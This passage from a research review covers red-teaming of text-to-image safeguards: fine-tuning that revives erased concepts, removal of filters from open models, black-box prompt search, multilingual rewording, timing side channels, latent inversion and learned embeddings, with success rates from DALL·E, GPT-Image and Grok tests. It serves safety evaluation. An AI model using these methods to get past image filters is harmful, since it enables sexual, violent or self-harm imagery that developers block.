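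Kim and Qi say that real-world attackers rarely have access to the diffusion model's internals, but that this access is essential for stress-testing. Their first point is fair for hosted services, but anyone attacking an open model has this access.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) lists further attacks that change neither the prompt nor the weights, including latent inversion, which recovers the starting noise that a model would turn back into a given picture.

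### Deleting the filters

Deleting a filter from an open model requires no optimisation. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 Reddit tutorial advertised as a five-second way to remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter.

The tester turns off every part that a user could delete and measures how often the remaining model produces prohibited pictures. If a developer is releasing the weights, this rate matters most, however well the filters work when they are on.

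The tester should also turn off steering. Pham and colleagues found SLD the hardest of the seven safeguards to defeat with embeddings, especially at its maximum setting, but they left its steering on during the attack.

### Retraining the weights

Patronus, the October 2025 defence that builds the image check into the decoder, is meant to resist attackers who can edit the code and retrain the model. Li and colleagues compared it with ESD and SafeGen, which alters the denoiser's visual representation of sexual content. They fine-tuned each denoiser on 200 captioned sexual images, then generated pictures from I2P prompts and measured how well the pictures matched the prompts.

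The tests used the CLIP score, which rises as a picture gets closer to its prompt. A completely black picture scored about 15 or 16. ESD reached 32.5 after one iteration (about two, according to the paper's introduction), and SafeGen reached 34.2 within ten. Patronus stayed at around 17.5 throughout. In a longer test, it resisted up to 2,000 images and 500 iterations, but beyond that it began to fail and sometimes produced unsafe pictures.

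If a model can generate an erased subject again after retraining on images of it, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject again. ESD's erasure failed after one or two iterations of retraining, which suggests recovery, since that is very little training for learning a new subject. A stronger test excludes the subject from the retraining images.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference. They erased a subject from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten other topics in turn, with 50 generated images for each. When the erased subject was golf balls, the topics ranged from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. A classifier removed any image that contained a golf ball.

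George and colleagues counted the subject as revived when a classifier found it in at least 30% of test pictures and the average CLIP score was within 0.02 of the original model's. Aladawi, Alam and Karray ran a similar test with the same thresholds in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). Both studies included Receler, which adds small erasing modules to the model and trains them against adversarial prompts. The percentages are the share of pictures in which the classifier found the subject before fine-tuning.

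| Method and erased subject | George and colleagues | Aladawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, golf ball | 0%; revived after 200 images | About 5%; revived after 50 images |
| ESD-u, Van Gogh's style | 8%; revived after 250 images | About 5%; revived after 300 images |
| UCE, golf ball | 1%; no revival | 80%; erasure had already failed |
| UCE, Van Gogh's style | 31%; erasure had already failed | 11%; no revival |
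| Receler, golf ball | 0%; no revival | About 5%; no revival |
| Receler, Van Gogh's style | 0%; no revival | 0%; no revival |

The studies agree that ESD-u, the variant that alters the layers outside cross-attention, is fragile and that Receler holds up much better on these two subjects. They disagree on UCE, which erased golf balls but not Van Gogh's style in one study and did the reverse in the other. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that their failure with UCE came from its settings or the format of the text vectors. One team's result for a method may not apply to another team's copy of it.

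These tests show that fine-tuning can bring back an erased subject even when the new images don't contain it. Those images are usually called "unrelated", which is partly misleading. Aladawi and colleagues started with the topics closest to the erased subject, so the 50 images that revived golf balls were probably of something similar. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning on seemingly unrelated images could restore erased concepts, in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. A customer who fine-tunes a protected model for an innocent purpose could therefore weaken its safeguard by accident.

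The definition of revival can also hide failures. In the nudity test in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the share of pictures with detected nudity rose from 24% to 73% with ESD, from 16% to 70% with the erasure method MACE, and from 0% to 61% with Receler. The study counts only ESD as revived because the CLIP scores for MACE and Receler stayed below the threshold. A low CLIP score means that a picture matches its prompt poorly, but it can still show nudity, so all three methods failed to prevent nudity in this test.

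### What surviving 500 steps shows

Let *τ*(*a*) be the number of fine-tuning steps that a particular training recipe *a* needs to restore a prohibited subject. A recipe includes the images, the learning rate and everything else that the attacker can choose. The protection is only as strong as the quickest recipe:

$$\tau_{\min}=\min_{a}\tau(a)$$

If a tester tries several recipes for 500 steps each and none succeeds, this shows only that *τ*(*a*) is above 500 for those recipes. One of them might still succeed at step 501, and an untested recipe might succeed within 50.

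Li and colleagues varied the attack, using several optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of images, but some of their results don't rule out a stronger one. When they retrained Patronus's decoder with the most effective optimiser, the error on unsafe images fell from 0.050 at iteration 30 to 0.032 at iteration 40 and 0.019 at iteration 50, the last in their table. That was still well above the original model's 0.003, but the error hadn't levelled off.

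Li and colleagues claim that an attacker needs ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation to break Patronus as to break the older defences. They accept that nothing can stop an attacker with unlimited data and computing power, who could always train a new model from scratch.

Aladawi and colleagues are less careful in describing their method for hardening models from which a concept has already been erased. They describe it as "guaranteeing" that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. But when golf balls had been erased with ESD-u, the method only delayed their revival from the first of ten stages to the fourth, and with ESD-x it made no difference. It prevented the revival of Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, but the highest detection rate was 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold for revival.

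Making a defence take more training to remove has some value. It can deter casual users, and if a fine-tuning service limits how many steps a customer can run, a defence that survives 500 steps could be all the protection the service needs. This is much less useful for open weights, because nobody can impose a limit and 500 steps is a small training job. Only one person has to do the retraining, since they can then share the new weights with everyone else.

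The attacker may also have an easier option. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* lists attacks that use a model's weights from before erasure. Anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so hardening a copy of it protects little in practice. Resistance to fine-tuning would matter more if a developer released a new model only in protected form and no unprotected model was nearly as good.

Testers can make these results more useful by continuing until the safeguard fails, then reporting how many images and recipes and how much computing time that took. Those figures set an upper limit on what an attacker would need, whereas "no failure in 500 steps" shows only that the recipes tried would take more than 500 steps.

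## Running the black-box tests

Without access to the weights, a tester has to learn about a safeguard by sending prompts to the system. On a hosted service each call takes time and costs money, and most calls end in a refusal or a harmless picture, so a black-box attack depends on choosing prompts that are likely to get past the safeguard. An attacker can look for them by studying the target's responses, searching on a surrogate model, or rewording the request in ordinary language. Many attacks combine these approaches.

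### Where the prompts come from

In RPG-RT, the attack from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites a request many times and is trained on the target's responses to each version. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran the attack on DALL·E 3, each round of training used 30 calls for each of 33 requests. Training on Gemini's scores instead of those of weaker detectors raised the success rate from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures.

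Even these successes depended on the attack's starting prompts. RPG-RT mostly repeated or recombined fragments of prompts that people had written, and it never succeeded when the team substituted simpler ones. A defender could therefore stop much of this attack by blocking the known starting prompts, but that wouldn't protect against other kinds of prompts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, reported much higher success rates for a search with better feedback. Against systems with several layers of safeguards, their attack succeeded 22.0% of the time with one picture per prompt and 52.5% with four. If every picture had the same independent 22% chance of success, four pictures would produce at least one success 63% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some prompts worked much more reliably than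 others.

The search used the numerical score from Stable Diffusion's image filter, which shows how close a blocked picture came to passing. A hosted service usually returns only a refusal, so the same search would probably do worse there. Developers therefore have a reason not to return filter scores to users.

An attacker with a surrogate model can do most of the searching where the defender can't see it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented an automated attack in *DREAM* and released prompts from it. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 of these prompts on hosted services. Half had been prepared against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter, and half against the same model with an image filter. Using Gemini to count successes, they found that 0.8% of the prompts worked on DALL·E 3 and none worked on GPT-Image-2.

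The low rates show that these prompts transfer poorly, but DALL·E 3 was still vulnerable to attacks that queried it directly. When attackers search for prompts on a surrogate, the service logs only the finished prompts, so a limit on calls per user gives little protection.

An attacker needs only a prompt box to try a reworded request. A person or a language model rephrases the request, and the attacker might send the result just once. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) prepared a large test of this kind for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, combining 42 base prompts with 27 languages and three prefixes to make 3,402 prompts. They found gaps in DALL·E 3's protection for languages with little training text.

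If a tester gets past the safeguards by rewording a prompt, that is bad news for the developer because other users can copy the wording without any technical skill. The result can also point to a specific fix, such as testing the filters in more languages. A failed attempt shows much less, since there are always other ways to phrase a request.

### What refusals and response times reveal

Villa and colleagues also used acceptances and refusals to learn how OpenAI's safeguards had changed between versions. They sent the same 84 adversarial prompts to both systems:

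| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 rejected | 11 | 18 |

DALL·E 3 accepted eight of the 26 prompts that DALL·E 2 rejected, so it was not applying DALL·E 2's filter to the user's text. It could still have applied the filter to the rewritten prompt that a language model in DALL·E 3 produces before the picture is generated. Villa and colleagues tested this by collecting 100 of the most harmful-looking rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3 and sending them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23.

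They had planned to treat even one such disagreement as proof that the filters differed. That would be valid only if a filter always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but the paper notes that a language model's refusals can vary. Chance is unlikely to explain 23 disagreements. The table shows bypass rates, not attack success rates.

Response times alone revealed a sequence of filters at different stages of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, including some that outsiders hadn't known about. DALL·E 2 used a list of blocked terms. In DALL·E 3, the language model that rewrote prompts also softened harmful ones. A developer who shows the same refusal message for every filter may therefore still reveal, through timing, which one blocked a request. Response time belongs in a threat model as something a black-box attacker can observe.

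### What to record

A developer can't tell what to fix from a success rate alone, so the tester should log every call, including the failures, and record whether the system refused the prompt, blocked a finished picture, returned a harmless picture or returned a prohibited one. Technical errors need their own label because counting them as refusals makes a safeguard look stronger than it is.

Developers can check their own records to see which stage blocked an attempt, but outside testers often have to record the stage as "unknown". Some systems give testers partial information. For example, DALL·E 3 returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture, so a tester could check whether a harmless result came from the rewriting.

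The number of calls should include those used to search for a prompt as well as those used to score it. *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported success rates of up to 92% for sexual content and 90% for violence. The method allows up to 100 calls per prompt, and Kharlapenko and colleagues typically used about 30 when they reproduced it. Without the number of calls, a reader might assume that the attack usually works on the first try.

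The model's name isn't enough to identify the safeguard either. The interface that Kharlapenko and colleagues used for OpenAI's GPT-Image models has two moderation settings: "auto", the default, and "low", which is much more permissive. Two testers could truthfully report results for GPT-Image-2 after testing very different levels of protection. They should record the date as well as the version and setting, because a company can change its filters without renaming the model.

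### Success rates on hosted systems

Kharlapenko and colleagues developed their own attack, RISE, which combines rewording with repeated queries. A language model writes general instructions for composing prompts, and the program keeps and revises the instructions whose pictures Gemini scores highest. After 2,500 calls, the program stops revising and uses another 1,500 calls to generate prompts with the five best sets of instructions. The team did not release the instructions or the prompts.

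Each prompt gets three pictures and counts as a success if people confirm that at least one is an explicit violation. If *k* is the number of calls per prompt, the average number of calls for one successful prompt is:

$$\text{calls per success}=\frac{k}{\text{ASR}}$$

For GPT-Image-2 in the final stage, this is 3 / 0.0327, or about 92. The table gives the results for nudity. The last column divides all 4,000 calls by the number of successes from both stages.

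| Target | Success rate during the search | Success rate in the final stage | Calls per success, final stage | Calls per success, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% | 23 | 36 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 32 | 42 |
| GPT-Image-2 ("auto") | 1.5% | 3.3% | 92 | 138 |

On Leonardo.ai, the more permissive service, RISE succeeded on 40.1% of prompts during the search alone.

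At a rate of 3.3%, an attacker who makes a few hundred calls should expect some successes. The attack also produces many failed calls, which a provider could look for unless the attacker spreads them across many accounts.

In the final stage of RISE, the program sends more calls to the instructions that are working and generates new scenes based on earlier results. The 13.3% rate therefore describes prompts that the attack chose itself, not the chance that RISE can produce a particular picture someone wants. Jin and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, gives every attack the same 400 requests.

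Earlier methods did much worse than RISE on DALL·E 3. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MacPrompt scored zero, and GhostPrompt had no successes by Gemini's count. These comparisons favour RISE to some extent because the team built it for hosted systems, gave it thousands of calls per target, and ran GhostPrompt without the full optimisation loop. The team also works for White Circle, a security company, and labelled the pictures itself.

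The 13% figure applies only to nudity. Some other categories had much higher rates:

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People checked the self-injury result for DALL·E 3 in full. The other figures are Gemini's counts, adjusted for its precision. For hate and suicide on the two newer systems, only one annotator labelled the sample used for that adjustment. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3 because the usual language model had found too few violations.

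The systems differ, but an overall ranking would be misleading because the order changes with the type of content. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest rate for nudity, but DALL·E 3 had lower rates than GPT-Image-2 for self-injury and violence. Nano Banana 2's 47.0% rate for self-injury is too high for small judging errors to explain.

### Changing only the threshold

Hosted systems differ in so many ways that a tester can't easily tell why an attack works on one and fails on another. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on their FLUX.2 system. Its moderation filters give content a risk score and block anything above a chosen threshold. The team compared a lenient threshold of 0.85 with a strict one of 0.05, keeping the generator the same.

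*Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FGPI, in which a vision-language model examines prompts together with their pictures and rewrites the prompts. One of the two attackers used a version of FGPI, and the other used curiosity-driven red-teaming. The team trained both under the lenient threshold, with Gemini as the judge. In tests under that threshold, 8.3% of the FGPI-style attacker's pictures and 13.0% of the curiosity-driven attacker's pictures were violations. Under the strict threshold, both rates fell to zero.

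The measured rates of zero also have a margin of error. The FGPI-style test consisted of 375 attempts (75 requests with five rewrites each), so the 95% interval for its rate extends from zero to about 1%.

Training both attackers under the strict threshold didn't help, and their success rates stayed at zero. These methods learn from successful examples, and the strict filter left them almost none. The system still wasn't secure, because RISE got some pictures through, succeeding on about 2.9% of prompts in one of its shorter runs. That rate is per prompt, with three pictures for each prompt, not per picture.

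Testing a local copy of a hosted system can greatly overstate the risk if the copy's filters are more lenient than the real ones. If they are stricter, an attack may fail in the test but succeed on the live service. A tester who doesn't know the real filter threshold should try several.

### Why 85.6% and 13% can't be compared

*Transstratal Adversarial Attack* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reported a far higher success rate against layered safeguards, averaging 85.6% across 14 models and 17 safety modules. The black-box attack uses language models to generate candidate prompts and an automated search to improve them. It is designed to get past prompt filters, concept erasure and image filters together.

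The 85.6% average is not directly comparable with RISE's 13.3%, partly because the targets differ. The average covers 14 models, including Stable Diffusion and hosted systems such as DALL·E and Midjourney, while RISE's figure is for DALL·E 3 alone. An average can also hide large differences between models. If all 14 models counted equally, the attack could have failed every time on two of them and still averaged 85.6%, provided it almost always worked on the other 12. The models are also from different periods, since GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 came out in 2026.

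Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored their FGPI-style run and found that changing the judge can produce a gap of this size on the same pictures. Xu and colleagues had reported 85.71% for FGPI on DALL·E 3, nearly the same as the average in the NeurIPS study. RISE's 13.3% includes only explicit violations that people confirmed.

The success rate also depends on how successes are counted. RISE's rate is per prompt, with three pictures for each. A rate per request would be higher if success with any one of a request's many rewritten prompts counted.

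The studies agree more closely about older attacks. Xie and colleagues say that attacks designed for a single layer are largely ineffective against several layers, and that their own method beat the previous best by "73.5%". The earlier methods averaged about 12% if that figure means percentage points, or about 49% if it means a relative improvement. *GenBreak*, another paper on automated attacks, similarly says that some methods produce very harmful images but use prompts that filters easily detect.

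### Why results go out of date

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security company, showed that a slightly altered version of a popular humorous prompt could make ChatGPT produce sexual and violent images. The BBC reported the finding, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". A day later, TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported that the researchers said small changes to the prompts still worked.

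Someone who retested only the original prompt after OpenAI's change might have found no successes and concluded that the problem was fixed. A useful retest would also include new variants and report their results separately. The results for the original prompt show whether the company blocked what the testers had sent, and those for the variants show whether the protection extends any further.

The press reports don't give enough detail for an exact comparison over time. The News International identifies the system as GPT-5.4, which is the name of a language model, so a later tester would need to know which image generator produced the images. The finding also has no success rate, so it shows that the failure was possible on the version Mindgard tested, but not whether OpenAI's change made the failure rarer.

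In July, Mindgard said the same technique worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Grok repeatedly refused when journalists tried the prompt themselves, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), but Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts could be true, because an attack that works once in 20 tries has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing ten independent tries in a row.

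A tester has to name the rule that a picture breaks, because companies' rules differ. SpaceXAI's terms of service warn users that some outputs may be sexual or violent, so a nude image from Grok might not violate the company's policy, even though a similar image from ChatGPT would violate OpenAI's.

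## Why defences that stop ordinary prompts can fail when the attacker has more access

M-ErasureBench, which Weng and colleagues released in December 2025, tests the same erased models under white-box and black-box access, so the two sets of results are easier to compare than most. Models that rarely draw an erased object when a user types its name often draw it when the user can submit input other than text.

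### The same erased models under both kinds of access

Weng and colleagues used three methods, ESD, UCE and Receler, to erase ten classes of object, such as airplanes and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For most kinds of input, an object detector then checked 1,500 pictures per method for the erased object. The unprotected model drew the object in 96.1% of pictures.

The benchmark covers three kinds of input. Text inputs are either plain prompts that name the object or adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. The other two kinds are learned embeddings and starting noise from latent inversion, which runs generation backwards from a picture of the object. An attacker with full access prepares the embedding or noise on the erased model, while one without it uses the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a surrogate. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the erased object.

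| What the attacker submits | Prepared on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | No model | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | A text encoder | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Surrogate | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, from slightly noisy pictures | Surrogate | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Learned embedding | Erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
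| Starting noise with an empty prompt | Surrogate | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise with an empty prompt | Erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Full access makes a large difference to attacks that use learned embeddings. An embedding fitted on the original model is probably close to that of the object's name, where the erasure works best. When the attacker fits the embedding on the erased model instead, the gradients reflect the erasure, so the search can find a vector that the erasure doesn't cover.

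The results with the noisy pictures support this explanation. Weng and colleagues added the noise to shift the embedding's meaning, and the rate for ESD rose from 41.2% to 74.0% without access to the erased model.

Receler's developers trained it against adversarial prompts, and the surrogate's embeddings failed against it, producing the object slightly less often than its plain name did. But embeddings fitted on the erased model itself raised the average rate to 56.0%, with results ranging from 18% for birds to 92% for dogs.

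### When a surrogate works as well as the real weights

UCE is an exception to the rule that more access helps attackers. With latent inversion and an empty prompt, UCE failed on 95.2% of pictures when the noise came from the surrogate and 94.9% when it came from the erased model. The difference is four pictures in 1,500. The two rates were identical in five of the ten classes.

This is probably because UCE edits the model's response to particular words. An empty prompt contains none of those words, so the edited model behaves almost like the original, and noise prepared on one works on the other. When the prompt named the erased object, access mattered again, with rates of 34.7% for the surrogate and 91.2% for the erased model.

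Naming the object also made the surrogate attack less successful against the other two methods. Its success rate against Receler fell from 79.0% with an empty prompt to 28.0% with the object's name. An attacker who can supply the starting noise does better by leaving the erased subject out of the prompt, because the name triggers the erasure.

A less closely matched surrogate sometimes works better. When Weng and colleagues prepared the noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the matching 1.4, the rate rose from 57.3% to 89.9% for ESD and from 79.0% to 90.5% for Receler. They suggest that the mismatch produces noise outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the object. They describe the rates with 1.5 as "consistently higher", but the rate for UCE fell from 95.2% to 78.1%.

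### What "black-box" assumes in this benchmark

The black-box attacker in M-ErasureBench can't inspect the erased model but can feed it a vector or choose its starting noise. A service that accepts only text allows neither, so only the first two rows of the table apply to its users. The attacker also has, as a surrogate, the model that the testers edited to make the target. Attackers on a hosted service rarely have a surrogate so similar to the target.

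Text-only services can still be attacked. Ring-A-Bell's prompts brought the erased object back in 66.7% of ESD's pictures, and an attacker might not need adversarial text. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes "indirect recovery", in which a prompt mentions things that usually appear with the erased concept without naming it.

Some services could carry out the white-box steps for the user. Image editors often use latent inversion, as Weng and colleagues point out. If an editor inverts an uploaded picture with its own erased model, the user gets the result of a white-box attack without seeing the weights. The same is true of a service that learns an embedding from a customer's photos. The rows for the erased model are the most relevant to developers of such products.

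The two inputs carry different risks, however. Latent inversion starts from a picture of the prohibited subject that the attacker already has, and with an empty prompt it returns something close to that picture. A learned embedding can produce pictures of the subject in new scenes.

Weng and colleagues also propose IRECE, a defence against latent inversion. Partway through generation, it uses the cross-attention layers to find the parts of the latent that match the erased object and replaces them with fresh noise. The erased model then finishes the picture. With noise prepared on the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

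All three rates are still higher than those for plain prompts without IRECE. The benefit also varied by object. With ESD, the rate fell from 90.7% to 9.3% for trucks, but only from 98.0% to 62.7% for automobiles. Like SLD, IRECE runs during generation, so it suits an editing service better than an open model.

### Steering away from a concept or removing it

Pham and colleagues suggested in 2023 that erasure methods were probably just filtering inputs. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea by distinguishing two mechanisms. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from a concept when prompted for it, but may still be able to generate it. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input.

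Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. For a picture *x* and a prompt *c*:

$$\log p(x\mid c)=\log p(x)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c)$$

The first term on the right is how likely the model is to draw the picture with no prompt. The second is how well the prompt fits the picture, and the third is the same for every picture. Avoidance lowers the second term for prompts that name the concept, so an attacker can still use other prompts, learned embeddings or an empty prompt. Removal lowers the first term, which Lu and colleagues call the "unconditional likelihood", so it should make the concept harder to produce by any of these routes. UCE's results with an empty prompt are what we would expect from avoidance.

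Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to find out which mechanism each one uses. They used several probes, which are tests for traces of the erased concept. Two of the methods, gradient ascent and the task-vector method, aim more directly at removal than ESD or UCE do. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE makes closed-form edits like UCE's, but repeats them to erase vectors that still bring the concept back. STEREO combines a search for adversarial prompts with fine-tuning.

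The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier's top guess was the erased object. The testers used UnlearnDiffAtk for prompt search. In the completion probes, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. In inpainting, the erased model filled a blank square in a finished picture of the object.

| Probe | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
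|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Prompt search | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Learned embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Added noise, best of 24 pictures | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
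| Inpainting | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 61.7 |

The rates for ordinary prompts are much lower than in M-ErasureBench, partly because the objects differ and partly because a detector that looks for an object anywhere in a picture will find it more often than a classifier will rank it first.

Testing an erasure method with only one attack can be misleading. Prompt search brought the erased object back in 7.2% of RECE's pictures and about the same share of gradient ascent's, so a tester who used only that attack would rate the two methods as similar. Learned embeddings brought the object back in 58.2% of RECE's pictures and 0.6% of gradient ascent's. When the original model ran the first ten steps of each picture and RECE finished it, the object appeared in 45.4% of them.

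STEREO resisted nearly every attack, but its rate rose to 21.2% when the original model ran the first ten steps. The task-vector method resisted learned embeddings but could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues accept that the two mechanisms are not mutually exclusive. The methods that looked most like removal also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

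Another test tracked what each model drew instead of the erased concept as the erasure grew stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or the task-vector method tended to settle on a consistent substitute, while those erased with either version of ESD drew varied pictures. This fits the theory. A model still guided towards a missing concept should draw the nearest thing it can, while a model that has lost the guidance could draw almost anything. Lu and colleagues warn that avoidance can sometimes give a consistent substitute too, so this test alone can't classify a method.

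### What the added-noise probe measures

The added-noise probe adds some random noise back after each denoising step, which lets the process reach pictures that the erased model would not normally produce. It needs no search and no picture of the concept. In some cases it produced images of an erased concept, a church, when both prompt search and a learned embedding had failed.

The rates are hard to interpret, however, because the probe made 24 pictures for each prompt, with different amounts of noise, and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. With UCE, the model still drew the erased object for 4.4% of ordinary prompts. If each picture independently had a 4.4% chance of showing the object, at least one in a set of 24 would show it 66% of the time. The probe's rate for UCE was 21.9%, so repetition alone could explain it.

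Lu and colleagues also compared the probe with two standard samplers that add ordinary amounts of noise. For ESD-u, the better sampler scored 13.8% and the probe scored 27.7%. For UCE, the figures were 18.3% and 21.9%. The comparison isolates the effect of the extra noise only if the standard samplers also had 24 tries.

A later study, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gave the probe one try per prompt. The probe brought back the erased concept in an average of 4% of cases across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. The number of tries probably explains much of the gap between the studies' results, although they also used different concepts and detectors.

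Lu and colleagues also support the probe with a theoretical argument, sketching a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a nonzero chance of returning. But they assume that traces of the concept remain in the model, which is the question at issue, and a nonzero chance could still be extremely small.

### Does reappearance prove that the knowledge is still there?

Some of these probes give the model part of the answer. In the inpainting probe, the blank square covered only 19% of the picture, and the classifier saw the whole picture. All seven methods scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the original model, probably because the classifier could usually recognise the object from the part that the erased model hadn't filled in. These rates are therefore very weak evidence of what the models retain after erasure. Lu and colleagues' CLIP scores are more useful because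 they cover only the filled-in square.

The completion probe also gives the model a head start, but that can't fully explain the results, because every method received pictures at the same stage. After ten steps, RECE turned 45.4% of them into the erased object, compared with 3.2% for gradient ascent. Some of the difference could still come from gradient ascent's general damage to the model, which would make it worse at finishing any picture.

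The same reasoning applies to learned embeddings. Rates ranged from 0.6% to 71.2% under the same procedure, so they must depend heavily on the model as well as on the pictures used to fit the embedding.

Latent inversion is the hardest case because the starting noise can contain the picture itself. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on an untrained network with random weights. Ordinary inversion "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48% of 50 pictures and Taylor Swift's face in 86%. A more exact version raised these rates to 60% and 88%.

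A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then only shrinks the latent, and each generation step enlarges it again by the same factor. If *z*<sub>0</sub> is the latent of the original picture, the "starting noise" after *T* steps is:

$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;z_0$$

Here *ᾱ<sub>T</sub>* is a small number fixed in advance by the noise schedule. The result is a faint copy of the picture, which generation restores perfectly even though the network has learned nothing.

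Real starting noise is much larger than a faint copy, which gives testers a way to spot the problem. If *D* is the number of values in the latent, the expected squared length at step *t* is:

$$\mathbb{E}\|z_t\|_2^2=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|_2^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

On the random network, the latents fell far below this length. Xiang and colleagues added a penalty for falling too far below it, and the random network's success rate dropped to 0% for both subjects. With 50 pictures per subject, the 95% interval for each result extends up to about 7%.

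M-ErasureBench used ordinary inversion without a control of this kind. Its rates of 93% to 95% show that the erased models can reproduce a picture from the right noise, but not that they still contain information about what the object looks like.

The penalty makes the evidence stronger. With it in place, Xiang and colleagues recovered nudity in an average of 91.7% of cases across eight erasure methods, and Van Gogh's style in 66.8% across a slightly different set of eight. Against STEREO, they recovered nudity in 97.5% of cases, while the best of five text-based attacks succeeded in 25.4%. For Van Gogh's style, they succeeded in 46% of cases and the best text-based attack in 0%.

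Still, a random network is an easy control to beat because it can't draw anything. A network trained on everything except the erased subject might rebuild an unfamiliar picture using general skills, such as drawing edges and textures. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. After they put the regenerated patches back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's. But a classifier no longer recognised a church, and the reconstruction was poor.

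Rusanovsky and colleagues tried to rule out freak results by checking how likely the recovered noise was. For noise drawn from a standard normal distribution:

$$-\log p(z)=\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2+\tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 values in its latent, so random noise nearly always scores close to 23,250. The ordinary church picture scored 23,050 and the shuffled one scored 23,890, noticeably further from the usual score for noise. Across nine erasure methods and six concepts, noise recovered from pictures of erased subjects was at most 2.49 times as far from the normal distribution as noise recovered from ordinary photographs. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the models "do not forget" the erased concepts.

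That conclusion is too strong, because the formula depends only on the length of *z*. It can show that the noise has a normal length, but not how often random noise would lead to the erased subject. A user who starts from random noise might never get noise that does.

Shi and colleagues tried to recover erased concepts without using a target picture. They compared the original and erased models to find internal features that responded less to a concept after erasure. During generation, they added the original model's response back to the erased model, using the same adjustment for every prompt. This met their standard for recovery in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and method. It succeeded in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted subjects. Random adjustments of the same size almost never worked.

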